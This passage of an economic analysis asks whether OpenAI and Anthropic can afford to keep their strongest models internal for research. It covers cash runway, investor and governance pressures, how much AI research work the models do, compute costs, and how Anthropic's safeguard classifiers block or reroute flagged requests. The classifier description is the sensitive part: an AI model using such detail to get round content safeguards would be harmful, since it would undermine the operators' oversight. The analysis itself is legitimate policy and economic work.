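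Most of Anthropic's net losses, $80.7 billion in the first half and $23.3 billion in the third quarter, came from an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and the company had to record the increase as a loss. The charge used no cash, so it doesn't affect how long the company can wait.

### How long the money would last

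Dividing each company's cash by its quarterly costs minus its quarterly sales gives a rough estimate of how long it could go without a new product. The adjusted margins imply costs of about $20.9 billion a quarter for OpenAI and $14.4 billion for Anthropic. The table assumes that these costs stay the same, each company starts with about $130 billion, and neither raises more money.

| Quarterly sales | OpenAI | Anthropic |
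|---|---|---|
| Stay at the third-quarter level | 3 years | No limit |
| Fall by half at once | 2 years | 5½ years |
| Stop altogether | 19 months | 27 months |

If OpenAI's sales fell by half, for example, it would take in $5 billion a quarter and spend $15.9 billion more than it took in, so its cash would last about eight quarters. A missed launch would be very unlikely to cut sales that much that quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic could each skip a whole generation of models without running out of money, and Anthropic could do so even without the proceeds of its IPO.

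OpenAI had a disappointing autumn, with run-rate revenue of $50 billion. If that is 20% below plan, the plan was about $62 billion, and the company is earning roughly $1 billion a month less than it hoped. A full year of that shortfall would use up about a tenth of its cash.

But both companies have promised to spend far more on compute than they do now. OpenAI has commitments of about $750 billion to the end of the decade (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*). Spread evenly over three years, that would be $250 billion a year, five times its current run-rate revenue of $50 billion. If sales stayed at that level, the company would run out of cash in about eight months, even without counting staff pay. Payments probably start smaller and grow as data centres open, which gives OpenAI more time.

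Anthropic's commitments are larger, at $895.4 billion, but Rijo describes them as spread over about two decades. Even payments would cost $45 billion a year, below the company's third-quarter revenue pace of $68 billion a year. If most of the payments fell in the first five years, the bill would approach $180 billion a year. Williams thinks Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

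A company with cash on hand can therefore delay one model, but its compute commitments limit how long it can go without growing. To meet those commitments, it needs much larger sales within a few years. The sales don't have to come from any particular model, but a policy of always selling second-best products might not produce them.

Suppliers can give a company more time by letting it delay payment in exchange for interest. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which the chipmaker Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash for chip rent. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic put off a dollar of rent for five years, it would owe about $1.56.

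Another agreement lets Google make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic conditional on revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the public documents. If sales slowed because Anthropic was holding back its best model, it might lose some of this funding as well as the sales. This is more concrete commercial pressure than investors' general wish for growth, though outsiders cannot tell whether the targets are easy or hard to meet.

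A shortage of compute, by contrast, makes waiting cheaper. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, explains in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that when new data centres are late, Anthropic has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy more expensive compute elsewhere. A popular new model would need even more of that expensive compute, so a company in this position gives up less profit by waiting than its lost sales would suggest.

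### How closely sales follow model quality

Both consumers and businesses spent less than OpenAI expected in October and November, according to *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026). The people who described the slowdown to the Wall Street Journal blamed much of it on GPT-6.2, which early testers had complained about in public. One wrote that he "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, although GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer impressed him.

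The dates don't fit this explanation very well. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in mid-November, so the model can't have caused a slowdown that began at the start of October. OpenAI also launched or extended several other models in October, without much visible effect on revenue. Perhaps its whole range had fallen behind rivals' models, or customers were waiting for something better. Forlini mentions growing competition, including Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which has been taking market share, and Amazon's new open model, Ergo, but both arrived too late to explain the October slowdown.

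Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed in the third quarter, to 47% from 144% in the second. Mowshowitz attributes this largely to a period when its models were weaker relative to others. Users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5; OpenAI's Astra was impressive; and Fable had problems over customer data retention.

Other causes may have contributed. Some observers think customers use AI less in the third quarter for seasonal reasons. Price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue growth between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Williams says demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products may be close to saturation. Anthropic also warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Pentagon had declared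 the company a national security risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes.

OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, about as fast as Anthropic's. By these figures, Anthropic had about 63% of the two companies' combined revenue in both the second and third quarters, so its share stopped rising but did not fall. If customers had been moving from Anthropic to OpenAI in large numbers, that share should have fallen. The exact share is uncertain because the companies may account differently for payments to cloud partners, but that should matter little when comparing one quarter with the next.

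Customers who were with Anthropic a year earlier were also spending about nine times as much, as a group, at the end of September (a net revenue retention of about 900%). Large-scale departures therefore seem unlikely, although an annual figure can hide some recent ones. Rolfes, who described customers as going "back and forth" between Anthropic and OpenAI, thinks Anthropic still has to show that they will settle on one company.

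The second quarter is better evidence of what happens when a company keeps its strongest model off the market. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled. For most of the quarter, only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 was on general release for just a few days before the government's directive. Revenue had also surged in March, when only staff could use Mythos Preview. Growth slowed later, in the quarter when Fable 5 was properly on sale.

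A company can grow very quickly on its second-best model as long as customers prefer it to anything else they can buy. When they no longer do, the pressure to release the best model grows. OpenAI is now in roughly that position, with flat sales and a much stronger model in-house. According to 박, it is preparing a new family of models for emerging markets such as cybersecurity and plans to expand ChatGPT advertising, which already brings in $3 billion a year at the current rate. Advertising could bring in money without a stronger model, but it would do little to win back a software company that prefers Claude.

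### What investors reward

Investors value both companies mainly for their growth. In June, when Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, Rolfes (2026) estimated in *Anthropic* that the company would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify that price, five to nearly seven times its third-quarter pace. Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Delaying one model by a few months would make little difference to sales in 2030, but permanently selling weaker models might make the target unreachable.

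OpenAI depends more directly on what investors think because it still has to raise money. In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then reduced its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By early December it had secured about $11 billion and given investors more time to commit, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). A financial adviser said none of their wealthy clients wanted to invest.

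Landymore reports that investors are frustrated by how little OpenAI discloses about its finances and how quickly it spends cash. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* that some investors reduced their commitments during a wider fall in the value of AI companies. Anthropic's flotation gave them another way to invest in AI, and one person who had invested in both companies called OpenAI the "biggest loser" from it.

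The missing $9 billion would cover less than three months of OpenAI's spending beyond its revenue, so failing to raise it wouldn't force the company to release anything soon. The damage to its reputation might matter more, because OpenAI hopes to go public in the first half of 2027. It would like to show faster growth by then, and releasing a well-received model is an obvious way to achieve that.

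Investors may also have reason to favour internal use. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the company's core business plan. He says the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic also told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research. In the November amendment, it said it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating its progress.

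Anyone who buys shares because of that plan is paying partly for Claude's work inside Anthropic, and might accept lower sales now in return for faster research. But the plan isn't necessarily a reason to keep models off the market, because Anthropic can sell a model while using it for research, and it needs the sales to pay for the compute for that research. These investors would probably object most to a rule that stopped Anthropic from using its own models.

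Anthropic seems to have played down such restraint while it was preparing to sell shares. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also took it to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone, apart from admitting outside evaluators. But after it went public, the company adopted its 14-day limit on using new frontier models for research and paused general releases without waiting for its rivals.

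### How investors reacted to withheld models

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, it was reportedly already preparing to go public. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, called withholding the model unusual for a company in that position but thought it could pay off in the long run. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, considered the restricted launch good for Anthropic's brand. He said working with a small group of companies to fix security flaws would appeal to chief security officers, who influence what large companies buy.

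Richard Whaling of Charlemagne Labs, a cybersecurity start-up, shared Anthropic's worries about misuse but suspected that Anthropic also lacked the chips to offer such a large model widely. By early estimates, Anthropic could charge participants about five times as much as for Opus. If Whaling was right, investors had little reason to object, because Anthropic could not have made the sales it was giving up.

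Anthropic's valuation rose from about $380 billion at the time of the April announcement to $965 billion by June. The decision to withhold Mythos Preview probably had little to do with the increase, because revenue was growing so fast, but it clearly didn't deter investors. The decision may have helped, since calling a model too powerful to sell also advertises the company's research.

Rolfes was more cautious. Before the S-1 appeared, he advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from its most capable models. He also thought AI agents become a larger operational risk as they get more autonomy, and that Anthropic could face legal liability and lose its customers' trust if one failed. An investor who weighs both concerns might prefer a delayed release to a rushed one that ends in disaster.

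Investors' reaction to Anthropic's pause in November is more direct evidence, because by then its shares were publicly traded and unhappy investors could sell. The shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, and on 4 December were trading 45% above the flotation price. Other news could explain the rise, and investors may have assumed that the pause would be short. They had just seen the company grow quickly while withholding its strongest model. A delay that let OpenAI or Google take customers would test their patience much more.

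### How far Anthropic's managers are protected

Shareholders who lost patience would find it very difficult to force a release. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares, which separate ownership from control.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | At most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on most matters | No |
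| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' share changes the balance of voting power a great deal, since Amodei owns only about 2% of the company, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*. People who spoke to The Information for *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* said the share was meant to help protect the founders from outside shareholders. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they will generally be unable to affect the result of any vote. But if most of the founders can't agree on how to use their share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders,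 according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, none of whom has a financial stake in the company. Current members include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and the chief executive of a global health charity. The trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's directors and would lose no money if the company delayed a release. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

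Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors who gave up revenue to keep a dangerous model off the market could cite this duty if shareholders sued.

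These arrangements let the founders wait, but also let them release a model that shareholders or employees consider too dangerous. They offer no protection against pressures that don't depend on votes. If shareholders sell and the share price falls, it becomes more expensive to raise money or pay staff in shares. Suppliers still expect payment, and Google can still insist on its revenue targets. For now, Anthropic's large cash reserve protects it from these pressures better than its voting rules do.

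### Google's different position

Google can fund its models from its other businesses, such as search advertising, so it could keep a model internal for a long time without needing to replace the lost sales. But data centres cost so much that in June it announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

If Google held back its own models, it would still earn money from Anthropic's growth. Google owns some of Anthropic's non-voting shares, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud services.

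The need for revenue doesn't seem to be the main reason companies release models. Google needs that revenue less than Anthropic or OpenAI does, yet it released Neon to everyone three weeks after limiting Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users in October. Its other reasons to release models include improving its own products and keeping customers from getting used to a rival's. Rolfes notes that Nvidia can offer strong open models cheaply because its main aim is to sell more chips, and that this would lower the prices Anthropic and OpenAI can charge for their older models while they wait to release newer ones.

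## Whether a strong model earns more in the company's own research or on sale

A company that can afford to delay selling its best model still has to decide whether the model is worth more in its own research or on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to measure how much of their research AI does, and their sales give some idea of what customers would pay for the same abilities. Researchers' use of AI takes little away from customers so far, but it is growing very fast.

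### How much research the models do

OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarises a report OpenAI published on 18 November.

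OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration* (2026) explains how the company makes estimates of this kind. An AI agent judges whether the task in each researcher's session succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and leaves out those whose outcome is uncertain. The omitted tasks may include a lot of exploratory research, where success is hardest to judge. Part of the improvement since March may come from staff learning which tasks to delegate.

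Agents are much better at some research jobs than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed also complained of agents' poor research judgement and "AI slop". OpenAI sampled some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited those to people, but they said Codex had helped to generate key insights about pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra.

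Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as one of three measures for the public to follow, along with how well people oversee agents and how a company divides its compute.

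The two companies' percentages can't be compared directly, because OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks that people chose to delegate, while Anthropic's is a share of all the work. An agent could succeed at half of what researchers give it and still lead very little of a company's research.

Claude does a much larger share of Anthropic's coding than of its research. It wrote 80% of the code in the spring, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and the company's October share filing put the figure for September above 90%. Claude can write nearly all the code without leading the project, because an engineer may still decide what to build, specify each step and review the result.

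Code output also exaggerates how much faster the work goes. VibeCodeHQ reports that by the second quarter, a typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code as engineers did between 2021 and 2025. In a March poll of 130 staff, the median estimate was that the best model let them produce about four times as much. TokenFeed's *Claude now writes 90% of Anthropic's code* adds that Anthropic considered the eightfold figure almost certainly too high and the true gain somewhat lower than fourfold. In August the company still thought AI had not doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

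The gap is probably there because typing is only a small part of research. Researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and decide what the results mean. Claude is improving at some of this too. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice was as good 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026, The Next Web reports.

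### How much faster research goes

METR has made the most thorough outside attempt to measure the effect of AI assistance on Anthropic's progress. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on it between August and October. The team examined internal test results for released and unreleased models, compute and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

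The result depends a good deal on the method. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR could not run a controlled experiment in which some teams worked without AI. Readers also can't check much of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and describes the redactions as a way to remove information that could accelerate other developers. Anthropic evidently thinks its research methods are worth hiding from rivals, even though it sells those rivals access to Claude.

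These measurements give a first estimate of *s*, the number of months of ordinary research progress that a model's owner makes in a month. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, *s* is about 1.7. A survey at OpenAI, described by The Rundown AI, suggests a similar number. In it, 101 people said how much of their team they would give up to have frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If they expected the remaining 60% to do the same work as before, each person would be about 1.7 times as productive. The choice was hypothetical, however, and the survey measures only what people believe about agents.

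If *s* is 1.7, keeping a model internal for three months would add about two months to its owner's lead over a rival that used no AI. But leading rivals have their own research models, so the gain depends on the difference between *s* and the rival's speed, *r*. If *r* is 1.5, the same three months would add 0.6 months, or less than three weeks.

METR's figure of 1.9 overstates the case for keeping any particular model in-house because it compares research today with research in the past. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much faster its own research moves than that of rivals who lack the model.

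### How much compute internal use takes

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October. OpenAI calculated this by pricing the work at the rates it charges API customers. These list prices do not show what the work costs OpenAI, as The Rundown AI points out about an earlier figure of the same kind, but they do show roughly how much the company could charge if customers used the same capacity instead.

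Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who each use $2,400 of model capacity a day for 250 working days. That comes to $600 million a year, or 1.2% of $50 billion, which is about OpenAI's current annual revenue run rate. Even if the company could sell all that capacity at full price, taking the models away from its researchers would barely increase its revenue.

Average use per researcher is probably higher than the median. In August the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by usage each used more than $7,000 a day, while the median was about $600, and Udinmwen puts the top users' more recent spending at $23,000 a day. If the average is three times the median, the total rises to $1.8 billion, which is still less than 4% of sales.

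Growth matters more than the choice of average. Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, describes a trend that fits the rise from $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Three more doublings would bring staff use to nearly 10% of sales, and between six and seven would make it equal to sales. The trend will presumably slow before then, because OpenAI doesn't have that many spare chips and researchers can supervise only so many agents.

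Agents that need little supervision would remove the second of these limits. OpenAI's agents already run for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. More than two-thirds of researchers have at least four running at once at the busiest point of an average day. Dividing $2,400 by 46 hours gives a list price of roughly $50 for an hour of an agent's time, although this mixes a median with an average. At that price, large fleets running day and night would cost far more than staff use does now:

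| Internal use | List-price value per year | Share of $50 billion in sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 researchers at $2,400 a day | $0.6 billion | 1% |
| 1,000 researchers at $7,200 a day | $1.8 billion | 4% |
| 10,000 agents running continuously | $4.4 billion | 9% |
| 100,000 agents running continuously | $44 billion | 88% |

OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, but only for a few days. A company that wanted to run 100,000 all year for its own research would have to stop serving most of its customers, unless it could get many more chips. It would do this only if the extra agents were still making useful discoveries. The time agents spend running is a poor measure of their usefulness, since an agent can spend eight hours on a bad idea.

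Experiments also use compute, and they competed with customers for it long before agents did much research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and about $2 billion to serving users. Agents increase the demand for experiments by making them easier to write and start. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although the company also had much more compute than a year earlier.

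Anthropic had $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expenses and $16.286 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If 1,000 of its researchers had used AI at OpenAI's October rate, six months of use would have cost $300 million at list prices, or about 3% of those expenses. Staff use could grow several times before it became one of the company's larger costs.

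An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips freed from one research project tend to go to another, so restricting a model's use in-house does not necessarily free capacity for customers. On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed. Use by other models rose by 17%, enough to offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in those workloads.

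Over a longer period, a company can rent or build more capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI also found in May that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply (*AI scaling*). A company can therefore get more chips, but at prices that make both internal use and sales more expensive.

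### Coding tools sell many of the same skills

Claude Code and Codex are agentic coding tools. A user describes a goal, such as fixing a fault in a program, and the model reads the relevant files and decides what to try. It then writes a request to edit a file or run a command, which ordinary software around the model carries out before returning the result. If a test fails, the model reads the error message and revises the code, repeating this until the tests pass or it needs a decision from the user.

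Much of AI research follows the same loop as repairing a crashed training run, which involves reading the logs, finding the cause, changing the code and checking that the run recovers. Anthropic describes Claude diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken pipeline before asking an engineer whether to deploy the fix. A bank needs the same abilities to repair failed payment software.

OpenAI's records suggest that the internal and commercial markets overlap, because agents help its researchers most with the kinds of work that software companies also pay for. The company sorts its researchers' use of agents into six phases of work: deciding what to pursue, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of the use was for research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning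 was still a minimal share.

A company that improves a model's coding for customers also gets a better research assistant. It can recover the cost of training from sales even if it cares mainly about research. Because the two uses overlap, withholding a model's research ability would also remove many of the skills that make the company's coding tool worth buying.

Coding tools already earn far more than researchers' internal use would be worth at list prices. Anthropic said in its February funding announcement that Claude Code's run-rate revenue was more than $2.5 billion, out of $14 billion for the whole company. That share may well have changed since then, but if it has held, Claude Code now brings in about $12 billion a year at Anthropic's third-quarter pace, 20 times the $600 million in the example of 1,000 researchers.

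Codex has spread well beyond programmers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that between August 2025 and early June, the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold among individual users and 189-fold in organisations. Growth from a small base can produce very large multiples, and these figures do not separate people who try Codex once from those who rely on it daily. Nearly 98% of OpenAI's own staff now use Codex, up from about 40% in August 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots*, which also notes that OpenAI is measuring the success of a product it sells.

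Epoch AI studied Codex using public records of the code that 41 core contributors added to the tool. It asked AI models to estimate how long each addition would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' days contained work that would have taken more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or chosen different projects.

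Some customers use coding tools for research unrelated to software. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford's business school, asked Claude Code to update a paper on postal voting that he had published five years earlier. It collected new data, ran the analysis and drafted a paper with little prompting. This saved a lot of labour, but Hall still had to pay a graduate student to check the work. The student found that the tool had missed some data and made several other errors, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026).

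### What customers pay for the newest ability

The price of any given level of AI ability is falling quickly. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. Roodman's estimate of a 47% fall each quarter compounds to about the same annual rate as Epoch AI's. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) put the fall at about 40-fold a year.

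A 13-fold annual fall means the cost halves roughly every three months. If selling prices follow, an ability that sells for $100 today would sell for about $28 in six months and $8 in a year. A company that keeps a model internal for half a year might therefore lose the most profitable part of its sales, even if no rival had overtaken it.

Falling prices for old abilities don't prove that customers will pay a lot for the newest ones. Willison (2026) summarises an August Financial Times article headlined "Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive". Anthropic's annualised revenue had still risen from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, because its customers wanted much more AI, mostly from cheaper models.

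According to the same article, however, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by 35% in the first part of the third quarter to more than $40 billion, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6 in July. That is an increase of about $10 billion a year. The launch can't account for all of it, and OpenAI later gave investors a much lower revenue figure. But even a tenth of the increase would exceed the value of 1,000 researchers' use at October's list prices.

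Price and access may explain the difference between the two launches. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8 and had problems over data retention. A new model can earn a lot if it is better at a price customers already accept, but a much more expensive one has to be good enough to replace work they would otherwise pay people to do.

Researchers may be among the customers most willing to pay for a strong model. Anthropic told investors that 6,000 customers each spend at least $100,000 a year. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 a day, or $600,000 a year, which is six times that minimum. Few outside laboratories could afford this much per researcher, and OpenAI's staff don't have to find the money from a grant. Still, OpenAI's usage suggests that a well-funded company doing similar work would be an exceptionally valuable customer.

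### Customers in science and engineering

Measured by use, science is a much smaller market for AI than software. According to an Anthropic study covered in eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, scientific tasks rose from 6% to just over 7% of Claude use by August 2025, while software development made up more than a third. The models have improved greatly since then. Task share is also a poor guide to revenue, because one search for a drug could be worth more than thousands of ordinary requests.

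The companies selling these models describe demand as strong. In OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026), Kevin Weil, then head of its science work, said scientists' use had been growing quickly. The document lists US government agencies and national laboratories among OpenAI's partners, which is evidence of interest from physicists and engineers but not of what they pay. OpenAI is more candid about its case studies of GPT-5 in science, calling them curated illustrations and warning that the model can invent citations, mechanisms and proofs that look plausible.

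Customer praise in companies' launch posts is marketing. The seller chooses whom to quote, often people with early access, and has no reason to include a laboratory that tried the model and went back to its old methods. Contracts and renewals are better evidence of demand.

Drug design offers some of that evidence. In January 2024 Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, agreed to help Eli Lilly and Novartis with particular drugs. The two companies paid a total of $82.5 million at the start and promised up to about $2.9 billion more if the projects met their targets.

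Alphabet also kept some of the technology for itself. Isomorphic and Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, and let outside scientists use it only for non-commercial work, so Isomorphic could earn money from drug companies without selling them the model. This arrangement is closer to Abramovitch's idea of in-house profit than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has done, but Isomorphic still relied on partners who knew how to test and sell drugs.

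Google used its research tool AlphaEvolve internally before offering it to customers. A user gives AlphaEvolve a program and an automatic test that scores it. Google's Gemini models propose changes, the system runs and scores the new versions, and the best ones become the starting point for another round. This works well for problems in engineering and mathematics where a computer can quickly tell which answer is better, but it is much less useful when each test takes a month in a laboratory.

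By the time Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it had spent more than a year using a better method the tool had discovered for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. It said the method recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute. A saving of that size would be worth $350 million a year to a company that spent $50 billion a year on machines. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

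Google Cloud began offering AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025, at least 19 months after Google first used it in its own data centres. For much of that time Google was already selling the underlying Gemini models, but it kept the software that turned them into a research tool for internal use. Selling the tool did not reduce Google's savings, because customers who schedule their own machines better do not make Google's data centres less efficient. For uses like this one, a company can sell a tool and keep its internal value.

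### When keeping the model would pay

The decision is difficult when a model would help competitors' AI research. Suppose each month of lead is worth *V* to the model's owner, and releasing the model would let rivals raise their research speed from *r* to *s*. Each month of internal-only use preserves a lead worth (*s* − *r*) × *V*. If the owner gives up *m* in profit each month by not selling the model, waiting is worthwhile only when (*s* − *r*) × *V* is greater than *m*.

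In the earlier example of a company six months ahead, the newest model earned $2 billion a month and an older one would have earned $1.2 billion, so waiting loses $0.8 billion a month. If a month of lead is worth $2 billion, the owner should keep the model in-house only if *s* exceeds *r* by more than 0.4. With *s* at 1.7, that means only if rivals are working at less than 1.3 times the ordinary speed.

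The leading companies are probably too close together for that. METR's estimate for Anthropic and the OpenAI staff survey use different kinds of evidence, but both imply a speed of about 1.7, with wide margins of error. A company further behind might gain more than 0.4, but the model's owner could refuse to sell to it while selling to everyone else, as Anthropic has tried to do with xAI.

This calculation may undervalue a lead. Progress made now could speed up later research, so a month gained this year might turn into several months next year. In that case *V* would be much larger than a month's profit from today's best product, and a smaller difference in speed would justify waiting. However, the owner still needs sales to pay for the chips for later research.

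More capable agents won't necessarily give a company a stronger reason to withhold its model from rivals. If every leading company's research speeds up from 1.7 to 3 times the ordinary pace, *s* and *r* rise together and the incentive doesn't grow. It grows when one company's model speeds up research much more than its rivals' models do, for example to 3 times the ordinary pace against their 2. In the example, each month of internal-only use would then preserve a lead worth $2 billion while giving up $0.8 billion in sales.

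## Whether a model can be sold without selling its research ability

Rivals can use a publicly released model to speed up their own research, which gives its owner a reason to keep it in-house. A company that could sell everything except help with AI research would collect most of the revenue and keep most of its lead. Anthropic has tried this with the Mythos-class models it has sold since June 2026. It can block a well-defined subject such as virology and still sell the rest of the model. AI research is much harder to block because a lot of it is ordinary programming, which many customers pay for.

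### How one set of weights becomes several products

Customers use a model through software that the company controls, so the company can run the same weights for everyone and set different rules for each group. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes three versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for ordinary customers, and Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity safeguards, was for selected partners. Anthropic planned to offer some biologists a third version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still on.

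A request to Fable 5 goes through these steps:

1. The customer sends it through an app or a programming interface.
2. Safeguard classifiers check it for a few sensitive subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation and, more narrowly, the development of frontier AI models.
3. If no classifier flags the request, Fable 5 answers with its full ability.
4. If a classifier flags it, Fable 5 does not answer. In an app, the request goes to an Opus model instead (Opus 4.8 at launch), and a notice tells the user which model replied.

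When a business builds Fable 5 into its own software, the programming interface by default blocks a flagged request and returns a reason, according to the system card that Anthropic (2026) revised two days after the launch. The business itself has to arrange for another model to take over. If it hasn't, its product may stop halfway through a task.

The classifiers are separate from Fable 5, so Anthropic can improve them without retraining the model, or switch some of them off for a customer it trusts. Weakening the model itself is less flexible, because removing an ability from the weights also removes it for security firms with a good reason to want it. Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing the hacking ability of Opus 4.7, an earlier and weaker model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*.

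### How much of the ability is on sale

In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback, and Anthropic considered the model's performance in those sessions effectively the same as Mythos 5's.

The 95% figure may overstate how much of the model's ability was on sale, because it depends on what people asked for, and a biologist who knew that Fable 5 would not help had little reason to try. The blocked sessions may also be worth more than average. Suppose 5 sessions in 100 trigger a fallback, and each would have been worth ten times as much to the customer as an ordinary session, perhaps because it involved designing a drug. Those 5 sessions would account for 50 of 145 units of value, or about a third. The loss would be smaller than that, since the older model's answer is still worth something.

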